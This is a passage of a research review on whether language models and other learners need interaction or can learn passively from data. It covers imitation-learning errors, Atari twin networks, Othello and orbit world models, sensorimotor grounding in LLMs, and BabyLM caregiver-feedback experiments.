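For a language model, the experts are the people who wrote its training text, and the missing information is whatever they knew but did not write down. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that lacks the name of a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". When a person names an author, the name is good evidence of who wrote the paper. The model treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence and continues as though Maxwell had written the paper. In a more dangerous example, from *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), a self-driving car that has learned from human drivers takes its own speed as a sign that there is no ice on the road.

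Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the text given to the model already reveals the missing information, and large when that text is ambiguous. The effect may be one reason language models make false statements, but both papers demonstrate it only in simple games.

### Repairing the mistake in training

An ordinary language model treats all preceding text alike, whether or not it wrote that text, so it has no simple way to apply the correction. Ortega and colleagues propose training it in. The model picks an action, which is added to the history, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done. Training moves the model towards the expert's answer. This method needs an expert on hand, and a fixed set of demonstrations, however large, generally cannot replace one. If the model opens the other box, the record does not show what it would have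 found there with the prize in the same place. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes later methods that avoid this limitation by making assumptions about the hidden information, for instance that it stays fixed throughout an episode.

Douglas and colleagues tried the simpler method of letting a model act and then training it on the results. They first trained a small model on games in which experts open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time, and only the experts knew the settings of the other five. Since the experts always succeeded, the model predicted that its own guesses would succeed too. The researchers then trained it on its own games, labelled as failures whenever it had the wrong code. The model learned how unreliable its guesses were, and the gap between its predictions of success and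 the truth, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. But this training did not reveal the code, and the model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

The learner needs to see how the lock responds. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text goes back into its training data with nothing to show whether it was right, further training will only confirm the model's delusions.

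A model that imitates can also misjudge what it will do later. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, while starting with hearts wins half the time whatever comes next. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with diamonds win, so two-thirds of the winners started with hearts. A model that copies the winners therefore starts with hearts two-thirds of the time, even though it would have won by starting with diamonds, because it would have chosen diamonds in the next two rounds as well. If it trains repeatedly on its own wins, it will start with diamonds half the time, then two-thirds of the time, and eventually almost always. More random games would not have taught it this, because they don't show how the model itself plays.

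### How mistakes compound

Imitation can go wrong over a long task even when no information is hidden from the imitator. The demonstrations show only the situations the expert got into. One mistake may put the imitator in a situation the expert would never have reached, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare the guarantees for two kinds of learner. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each step can cost at most 1, and a pure imitator departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations the expert meets. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

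$$J(\text{imitator}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The imitator has about $T$ chances to slip, and each slip can spoil up to $T$ steps.

Their method, DAgger, lets the learner act while the expert says what to do in each situation the learner reaches. Training uses all the examples collected so far, and the cycle repeats. No reward is involved. The learner's actions select the situations, and the expert supplies the right answers. If the learner ends up with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations it gets itself into, then

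$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound for the pure imitator is 100 extra mistakes, which guarantees nothing because there are only 100 steps. The bound for the corrected learner is 1, provided that each slip loses no more than one step. These are worst-case bounds, and a typical imitator may do much better. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the squared term with a simple case in which the imitator never recovers from its first slip. In that case, it loses about 37 steps on average. In an example that Ross and colleagues cite, where a second slip can cancel the first, it loses about 29. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, so correction does not improve the guarantee.

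Pure imitation also has better guarantees under some conditions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses imitators trained with the same kind of log loss as language models. It assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and that the learner uses one set of parameters at every step. The bound then grows only in proportion to $T$, because the learner also learns more from longer demonstrations. Correcting the learner on its own mistakes cannot improve on this without further assumptions. But people do not always continue a text in the same way, and Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth can return when the expert's choices vary.

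Language models can become less accurate after making mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. They replaced the models' earlier answers with histories in which a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The score depended only on whether the model correctly added the latest number to its previous total, so an earlier wrong total did not by itself lower the score. Making models larger did not solve the problem.

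Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which were trained with reinforcement learning, kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Practising on their own output may have helped, but these models could also no longer see their earlier reasoning and worked out each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason first, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a written counter accurate when they only had to add 1 each time, on a task where they failed to keep an accurate running total.

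### Walking kittens and carried kittens

Held and Hein's carousel experiment with kittens tested whether control itself matters for learning. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reports that the kittens spent three hours a day in the carousel for eight weeks. Held and Hein later tested them on a visual cliff, which has an apparent drop on one side and a shallow edge on the other. Only the kittens that had walked in the carousel avoided the apparent drop. Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement is crucial for learning to use sight.

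Held's group tested whether the carried kittens had simply become less willing to move in response to what they saw. The group let kittens walk with one eye exposed and carried them with the other exposed. The same kitten later passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed them with the other, which a general reluctance to move cannot explain.

Experiments with adults suggest that being in control isn't always enough for learning. Held's group had people wear prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift. Those who moved around in a wheelchair did not, whether an experimenter pushed it or they controlled it themselves. The people who controlled the wheelchair could influence what they saw next, but got no practice in relating it to the movements of walking.

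Other researchers had trouble repeating Held's results, particularly those with kittens. One team suspected that the carried kittens had paid less attention to their surroundings. It gave some kittens moving toy cars to watch, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups later distinguished depth on the visual cliff, even though they had not walked around. Kittens that had similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention could not distinguish depth. Attention therefore explains the kitten results fairly well, and it is also a rival explanation for many of the experiments on infants.

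Bermejo and colleagues point out that the attentive kittens were still active in some ways, since they could move their heads or control the cart. They argue that activity comes in several kinds and degrees, which may be one reason the results are hard to repeat. The carried kittens also had a problem besides lack of control. They could make some movements, but these did not have their usual effect on what the kittens saw, and Held's follow-up work suggested that such a mismatch is itself disruptive. A language model in pretraining has no comparable problem, because it takes no actions.

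### Why the passive network fails

Ostrovski and colleagues' twin networks both make the same kind of update from the same data, so attention is not a concern. The passive twin still generally failed. After 100 million training steps, the twins preferred different moves in more than three-quarters of situations on average. The researchers tested three possible causes.

One possible cause of the performance gap between the passive and active networks was bootstrapping, in which a network learns partly from its own estimates. These networks estimate the value of each move, which is the score they can expect to gain after making it, and usually play the move with the highest estimate. To update an estimate, a network adds the reward that followed the move to its own estimate for the next situation, so one overestimate can cause others. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore had the passive network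 learn from the active network's estimates instead. It stopped overestimating relative to the active network, but the performance gap narrowed only a little.

They also removed these guesses by starting the passive network as a copy of a skilled player and training it to predict the scores that player went on to get. Its predictions became accurate for the moves in the record, but its play still collapsed. They concluded that bootstrapping makes the problem worse but is not its main cause. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) attributes a somewhat larger role to bootstrapping, because performance on most games fell less when networks learned from actual scores.

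Data coverage mattered more. When the active network made more random moves, the data included more moves it would normally avoid, and the passive network came closer to matching its performance. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference, presumably because it did not add unusual moves to the data. Storing more past games mostly delayed the passive network's decline, and extra training on the same data worsened its performance.

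The remaining cause was function approximation. A network uses shared weights to estimate the values of different moves in different situations, so an update for one also changes its estimates for others. If a move is rare in the record, little stops its estimate from drifting too high. When the twins shared all their layers except the last, and only the active network trained the shared ones, the passive network played as well as its twin. Training only its last layer greatly limited how far its estimates could go wrong. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) supports this explanation. It found that an update on 32 recorded moves can change the network's preferred move in a significant proportion of situations, and that this happens far less in linear networks.

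A network that learns to predict its surroundings can still have this problem. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the comparison between active and passive agents on 31 tasks, mostly simulated robotics. Their agents first learned to predict what would happen, then practised inside their own predictions. The passive agents generally did worse. During practice they learned to exploit errors in their predictions, and the resulting behaviour led them into situations missing from their data.

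Data from an agent that had explored widely reduced this gap, even though the passive agent had no influence over what was collected. The passive agent could also recover the active agent's performance by acting for itself, with interaction equal to only 6% of its fixed dataset. That proportion is not always enough. In an Atari experiment in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), a network that generated 10% of the data it shared with its twin still did significantly worse.

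### From game players to language models

The Atari networks can assign a move a higher value because it is missing from the data. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate its data, so being missing does not make a continuation more likely. The tandem result is therefore poor evidence that pretraining fails to teach a model about the world.

It is more relevant to training on human preferences, where a model learns to produce answers that score highly. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adapted the tandem design to this case, using main models with 770 million parameters. Throughout training, the model being trained wrote pairs of answers, a separate model picked the better answer in each pair, and the update made that answer more likely relative to the other. Tang and colleagues then trained another copy of the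 starting model on all the saved pairs, without having it write any of its own.

When the copy received the same pairs in the same order, it learned the same thing as the original, apart from tiny numerical differences, because the same starting point and the same updates produce the same model. Influence over the data helps a network like this only because it keeps the data changing to suit the learner. The Atari twins' data did not adapt to them in this way, since the twins either started from different random weights or learned from a player that had stopped changing.

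When Tang and colleagues shuffled the saved pairs, the copy lost most of the advantage on three of four datasets, though on the fourth it came much closer to the original. The copy was still trained on every answer, but often at a stage when it was unlikely to write that answer itself. A little shuffling did no harm. Training a new copy on pairs written by the finished model, whose answers were better, produced only a slight improvement.

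This is the best evidence here that a language model can benefit from learning from its own current output. But it comes from small models whose answers were scored by a preference model, so it doesn't show that passive learning limits what a model can know or which problems it can solve. It also doesn't show whether on-policy data help a model keep its earlier abilities.

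## How much do models learn about the world without interacting with it?

A model that only predicts its data can learn a great deal about the world, and even how to run simple experiments, because the data often record what happened when somebody else acted. But some models that predict accurately fail on new tasks that depend on the same facts, and language models' ratings of the smells and movements associated with words match people's ratings less closely. Results from 2026 suggest that a lack of interaction is not the main cause of some of these shortcomings.

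### Other people's actions in text

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the internet is full of records of people trying things and seeing what happens, from scientific articles to descriptions of debugging. A model that reads a debugging thread may see a wrong guess, the change somebody made to the code, the error that followed and the eventual fix, which together form a series of interventions and their results.

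Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains that next-token prediction can teach a model different things from text that describes situations, actions and results, depending on which part comes last. Continuing "she let go of the glass and it" requires predicting the result of an action. Continuing "the soup was bland, so he added" requires predicting an action that suits the situation. Continuing "the glass was in pieces because she had" requires working back from a result to the action that caused it.

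### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn to experiment from records alone. Their simplest task has five variables connected by a hidden network of causes that changes every round. The agent gets five steps in which to set variables and see what else changes. It is then told to make one of them as high as possible. An expert program solved many rounds by setting each variable in turn, working out the network and choosing the best intervention. The agent was a neural network trained only to copy the expert's recorded actions.

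In the training rounds, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though a shared cause could make them correlated. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E. The agent, now acting for itself, still earned close to the highest possible reward. A simple rule, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest E, could have earned some of that reward. But the agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched this rule or three others, two of which used only correlations.

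This result is consistent with the example of the prize and the frog, where the expert knew something the record left out. In Lampinen and colleagues' task, the expert starts out ignorant and its experiments are recorded, so the record contains everything its later choice depends on. The agent can copy the whole procedure, as long as it can act for itself when faced with a new network. In follow-up experiments, observing a new network without intervening was not enough.

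Explanations helped in a harder game, where objects differ in colour, shape and texture, and the agent isn't told which of these matters. After three trials with a wand that changes an object's features, it earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in the correct feature. During training, some agents also had to predict explanations, such as a statement that shape was the correct feature. Agents trained without explanations learned the game less readily. Language can also resolve confounding that the rest of the data cannot. In another version, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Those that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the odd shape, and those that had learned explanations about texture chose the one with the odd texture.

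Lampinen and colleagues also tried a text version of this game on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could solve cases where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had picked examples that worked well for the two familiar features, and the model chose from a short list of actions.

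These problems were small and simplified. The causal networks had no loops and allowed few possible experiments, and the agents had an unlimited supply of nearly perfect demonstrations, which real text does not offer. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies, and they do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

### Looking for a board inside a predictor

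A model can predict well by memorising surface patterns, or by keeping track of the situation that produces them. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs they trap. They trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The model was given neither the board nor the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers left out of the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

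Li and colleagues looked for the board using probes, which are small separate networks trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with at least a quarter when the same kind of probe was applied to an untrained model.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the model finish its prediction. The predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board, which is much better evidence than the probe result alone that the model relies on this representation.

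Probes limited to weighted sums of the model's activity had error rates above 20%, which suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model stores it simply, by recording whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is rather than whether it is black or white. Because the turn changes with every move, a simple probe that looks for fixed colours misses the pattern.

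### Predicting orbits without gravity

Othello models pass this test, but a representation that works for predicting moves might be little use for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested a trained predictor on a new task. They trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

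They then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. A model that already represented these quantities should need few examples, but this one's predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that described them, they got a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true masses and distances recovered Newton's law every time.

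They found something similar in Othello. When they trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the right next moves. Predicting legal moves doesn't require distinguishing between boards that allow the same ones. Pretraining still helped. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to identify which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy if it had first been trained to predict moves, and 75.4% if it had not.

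Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the model's failure to learn gravity to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with a separate token for each, so the model had to learn which bins were next to each other, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave a model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it learned to cope with small errors. This model predicted orbits well, but it represented the shape of the ellipse, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton explained them with gravity.

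The force appeared when they limited the model to the two most recent positions. Newtonian mechanics shows why. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\mathbf{F}_t$ the force on it, $m$ its mass and $\Delta t$ a short time step, then

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \frac{\mathbf{F}_t}{m}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. The model can't recognise an ellipse by its shape from only two positions, so it has to calculate the bend.

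| What a probe recovers ($R^2$) | Model sees 2 positions | Model sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Both models learned passively, so interaction was not what the original model lacked. The model that saw 100 positions also made better predictions, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would end up with the one that learned ellipses. However, Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation and probed only for the force. They did not test whether the model could apply it to a new task, which the earlier model failed to do.

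Large language models have read Newton's law of gravitation but may not recognise when to use it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values. Most of the results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and 2025 models, and the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Purely passive training cannot explain the poor results, because developers had also trained these models with reinforcement learning.

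### Smells, textures and movements

Much of what people know about a flower comes from smelling and touching it. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 English words with ratings from four models on 18 scales. Seven scales were general, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, including internal sensations, and five measured how much they use different parts of the body. For each scale, the study tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table counts the scales on which the study found no evidence that the model agreed less.

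| Model | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Models may do worst on movement because people seldom describe it in writing, or because understanding it requires a body. Xu and colleagues mention both explanations, but their data cannot distinguish between them. GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales related to sight. The two models also differ in many other ways, so images may not explain all of the improvement. Learning from images is also still passive learning.

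Further passive training can close much of the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of about 2,400 words. They compared which words the model and people treated as similar, such as whether pasta is more like noodles than roses. The correlation between the two rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.577, so the model had not just memorised English answers. But training in a question-and-answer format barely improved its ratings, so some of the improvement may come from learning to use a rating scale rather than from a better grasp of what things feel like.

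What models report when asked also differs from what they bring up themselves. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", as people had done in earlier studies. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. They also differed from people in which words prompted which kinds of answer. Their correlation with people never exceeded about 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate above 0.9. But when asked for direct ratings on similar scales, the best model came within about 0.1 of human agreement. Larger models did better on the ratings but not reliably better on the lists.

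### Words from a child's camera

A model can also learn passively from what a child sees and hears. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child from 6 to 25 months old. The network received still frames paired with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. Training made its representations of matching frames and words more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. A single frame doesn't show whether "ball" means the ball, the rug or the hand, but over many frames the ball appears with the word most consistently.

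In the test, the network had to match a word to one of four pictures. It did well on 22 kinds of object and place from the child's own recordings, but only modestly on 64 kinds from other images. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the work with more than 500 hours of video from three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to link words and objects, so the original result evidently did not depend on one child. The networks could also apply some of what they had learned to another child's videos and to photographs on plain backgrounds.

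Like the carried kitten, the network had no control over what it saw, but it did learn. However, the child had chosen where to look, and the adults were often talking about what the child was doing, so the recordings probably keep one of the main benefits of a responsive partner, hearing a word while its object is in view. Neither study trained a comparable network that could choose where to look or get a reply, so they don't show how much faster or better such a network would learn. Both also tested mainly concrete nouns, which are the easiest words to learn by matching sounds to pictures.

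### The baseline for interactive training

Passive training can evidently teach a model to link words to objects, represent situations it never sees, and use strategies for experimenting, so none of these abilities is enough to show that interaction has taught a model something new. Passively trained models fail most clearly at applying knowledge to an unfamiliar task and at matching human ratings of sensation and movement. It isn't clear that interaction would fix either failure. The fixes found so far, such as showing a model less of an orbit at a time or training it on a few thousand rated words, were also passive.

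Interaction is hardest to replace when nobody has recorded the answer. Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned how to experiment entirely from other people's results, but they still had to intervene to find out how a new network worked.

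## Do small language models learn language better from a teacher that responds?

So far, small language models have not reliably learned more grammar from a responsive teacher than from text alone. A teacher's responses can still help a model write grammatical sentences more often or tell more coherent stories. These experiments test the developmental idea more directly than work on large models, because the small models get no more words than a child might hear.

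Nearly every English sentence illustrates English grammar, so a model with enough text can learn it passively. Children learn it from far fewer words. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a child has been exposed to between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13, while large models train on roughly 10 trillion. If responses from other people explain part of that gap, responses should also help a model that has little text.

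### A competition with a child's word budget

In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. The organisers added an interaction track in 2025, and *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) sets out its rules. A student model could learn from a larger teacher model, but any text the teacher wrote for it counted towards the 100 million words. The student could generate at most another 100 million words, and it had no access to the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words.

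The organisers built two example systems. One rewarded the student for utterances that were unlikely to make a caregiver ask for clarification. In the other, the student completed a text and a teacher rewrote the completion to be more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student then trained on the rewritten version and learned to prefer it to its own completion.

No entry in the interaction track beat the models in the text-only track. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) say they merged the interaction track into the others for 2026 because of this result and because too few teams had entered. Teams may still use a teacher, but their models now compete directly with models that learn from text alone.

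Much of the interactive entries' disadvantage could come from their architecture, so this result doesn't show that interaction was useless. A model that holds a conversation has to produce text from left to right, whereas the best text-only models also learn to fill gaps using the words on both sides. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares passively trained models on BLiMP, a widely used grammar test. The best model trained on up to 100 million words scored 86%, while GPT-2, which works only from left to right, scored 75%.

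### Telling sentences apart and producing them

BLiMP consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. Fourtassi (2026), in *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, gives the example "The dogs in the park are jumping", which becomes ungrammatical if "dog" replaces "dogs".

BLiMP has 67,000 pairs of sentences, with one grammatical sentence in each pair. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score about 90%. A similar test called Zorro uses only words that are common in speech to children.

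Minimal pairs test whether a model can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, even in constructions it rarely uses. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a probability of two in a billion and the ungrammatical one a probability of one in a billion, although it would almost never produce either. A production test measures how many of a model's utterances are grammatical when it writes freely. It covers only what the model happens to write, so a model can do well by keeping to simple sentences.

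The two kinds of test also catch different mistakes. Fourtassi reports that at least 40% of young children's grammatical errors come from leaving out a required element, as in "Need some milk". BLiMP and Zorro don't test for these omissions.

Testing a model's language production requires a way to judge whether its utterances are grammatical. *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations* (2024) trained a classifier on the decisions of three annotators, who judged whether children's utterances in 20 transcripts were grammatical in context. The classifier makes mistakes, such as marking "come down the street" as ungrammatical in one later experiment.

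### From caregivers' responses to rewards

Caregivers rarely correct a child's grammar outright, but their responses contain hints. In Fourtassi's example, a child says "Need some milk", the caregiver answers "Hm?", and the child then says "I need some milk". *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children’s Grammatical Errors*, a large study of transcripts, found that caregivers are more likely to acknowledge an utterance if it is grammatical. Because each child receives all of these hints, researchers can't easily test whether children learn from any one of them, but they can give a language model one kind at a time.

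In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* (2026), Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi trained models on speech to children, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that imitated caregivers' clarification requests. After this training, the models produced more grammatical utterances but did no better on difficult grammar benchmarks.

In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) extended the method to several kinds of feedback. They first pretrained small networks on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, using only the caregivers' speech.

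Next, they paired each child's utterance in the archive with the caregiver's response and used software to score the response. One score measured structural alignment, which means that the caregiver reuses the child's sentence pattern. The software labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, then compared the pairs of neighbouring labels. With $C$ for the set of pairs in the child's utterance and $R$ for the set in the response, the score is

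$$\frac{|C \cap R|}{\max(|C|, |R|)}$$

Suppose a child says "I want milk" and the caregiver answers "You want cold milk". The child's pairs are pronoun–verb and verb–noun. The caregiver's are pronoun–verb, verb–adjective and adjective–noun. The two sentences share one pair, and the larger set has three, so the score is 1/3.

Liu and colleagues then trained a reward model for each kind of feedback to predict the score from the child's utterance alone. In the last stage, they gave the pretrained network the first word or two of an utterance, had it complete the rest, and used the reward models to train it on the results with reinforcement learning. The network received only a numerical score, without the text of any reply.

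Liu and colleagues had the networks generate up to 10,000 utterances per run. They then estimated how much each reward changed the chance that an utterance was grammatical, adjusting for its length and for made-up words. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Kind of feedback | What earns a high reward | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | The caregiver would reuse the sentence pattern | +7.7 | +6.0 |
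| Clarification requests | The caregiver would not ask "huh?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgments | The caregiver would say something like "okay" | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Affective feedback | The caregiver would respond warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | The response would stay close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except those for acknowledgments. With structural alignment, about one in 13 utterances became grammatical after 1 million words of pretraining. Extra training alone can't explain the gains, because every reward used the same procedure and two made grammar worse. A separate method based on grammar-correction software gave largely the same pattern. After only 100,000 words of pretraining, the results were too noisy to interpret, partly because the networks produced so many made-up words.

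Structural alignment probably helps because adults mostly speak grammatically, so they are more likely to reuse a child's pattern if it is well formed, even when they aren't trying to teach. Semantic contingency may do harm because caregivers also keep the child's meaning when they correct a mistake. If a child says "he a lion" and the mother answers "Yes, he's a lion", the two sentences are close in meaning, so the reward model learns to give the mistake a high score. A network trained with this reward did produce "he a lion". A child would hear the correct version in the mother's answer, but the network got only the high score.

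The rewards that made grammar worse also had effects that might help a learner. The semantic contingency reward led to more nouns, verbs and other content words, and the affective feedback reward led to longer utterances.

### Is the problem the feedback or the method?

None of the caregiver rewards reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro. One possible reason is that a single number per utterance is too crude to teach grammar, since it doesn't show which word was wrong. Another is that caregivers' responses contain too little information about the constructions in the tests.

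Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and used it as an idealised reward in the same RL procedure. The networks' scores on minimal pairs rose, and their own utterances became more grammatical. This is evidence against the first explanation, because the networks still received one number per utterance. The method can teach grammar if that number is informative enough.

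However, the idealised reward model had been trained on the labelled sentences in BLiMP and Zorro, the benchmarks used to test the networks. The networks did not train on those sentences directly, but their rewards came from a model that had. The result therefore shows what RL can do with feedback based on the tested constructions, which no caregiver provides.

Real responses may still contain such information. Some of it may have been lost when software reduced each response to a score, and more may have been lost when the reward model had to predict that score without seeing the conversation. A mother may say "huh?" because her child mumbled or used the wrong word for a toy they can both see. The transcripts also leave out her face, gestures and where she was looking.

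It is harder to tell whether a network that produces more grammatical utterances has learned any grammar. The training may only have elicited patterns the network already knew, by making it more likely to use them. Sentences from the structural-alignment networks include "he is a turtle", "i am a monkey" and "so that is a duck", which suggests that they improved partly by relying on a few safe patterns. The analysis adjusted for the length of sentences but not for how simple they were. However, negative feedback should teach a network to avoid bad patterns, and BLiMP and Zorro mostly don't cover the mistakes that the rewards could correct. Liu and colleagues leave the question open, and answering it would require tests built around those mistakes.

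Passive learning can produce the same split between the two kinds of test. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bastian Bunzeck and Sina Zarrieß, who found that training small models on speech addressed to children helped with production but not with comprehension. So a better production score with no gain on minimal pairs can occur without interaction. To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers could train a second network by prediction alone on the utterances that earned high rewards. Liu and colleagues did not include this control.

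### Dialogue and storytelling

Caregivers' hints are about single utterances, but much of what children learn is how to take part in a conversation. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, including the children's side. They tested it with pairs in which a caregiver's line was followed by either the child's real reply or a random one of the same length.

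They then compared two ways of training the model further. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) used fixed pairs of replies and made the better one more likely relative to the other. The better reply came from either a real child or a larger language model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm, rewarded the model's own replies. Padovani and colleagues tried four PPO rewards: the reply's similarity to the larger model's answer in wording, its similarity in meaning, a rating from another model, and the probability the larger model assigned to the reply.

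| Training | Prefers the real reply (%) | Zorro (%) | Entity tracking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on dialogue only | 64.3 | 65.5 | 30.7 |
| DPO with children's real replies | 68.4 | 64.8 | 32.7 |
| DPO with a larger model's replies | 64.9 | 62.7 | 31.3 |
| PPO, range over four rewards | 60.6–63.7 | 62.5–65.2 | 16.2–36.0 |

DPO with real replies, a passive method, was better than any of the interactive versions at picking out the real reply. None of the methods improved grammar. But the comparison favours DPO because it trained on the same kind of pairs that the test used, whereas the PPO rewards depended on other models to determine what counted as a good reply. PPO training was also unstable, and Padovani and colleagues describe the project as a pilot in which they did not search extensively for good settings.

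Pretraining on dialogue had a drawback too. A BabyLM baseline trained on more varied text was worse than the dialogue model at recognising real replies, scoring 58.1%, but better on Zorro, scoring 77.7%. The baseline had also seen far more words, so the difference may not be due to the kind of text.

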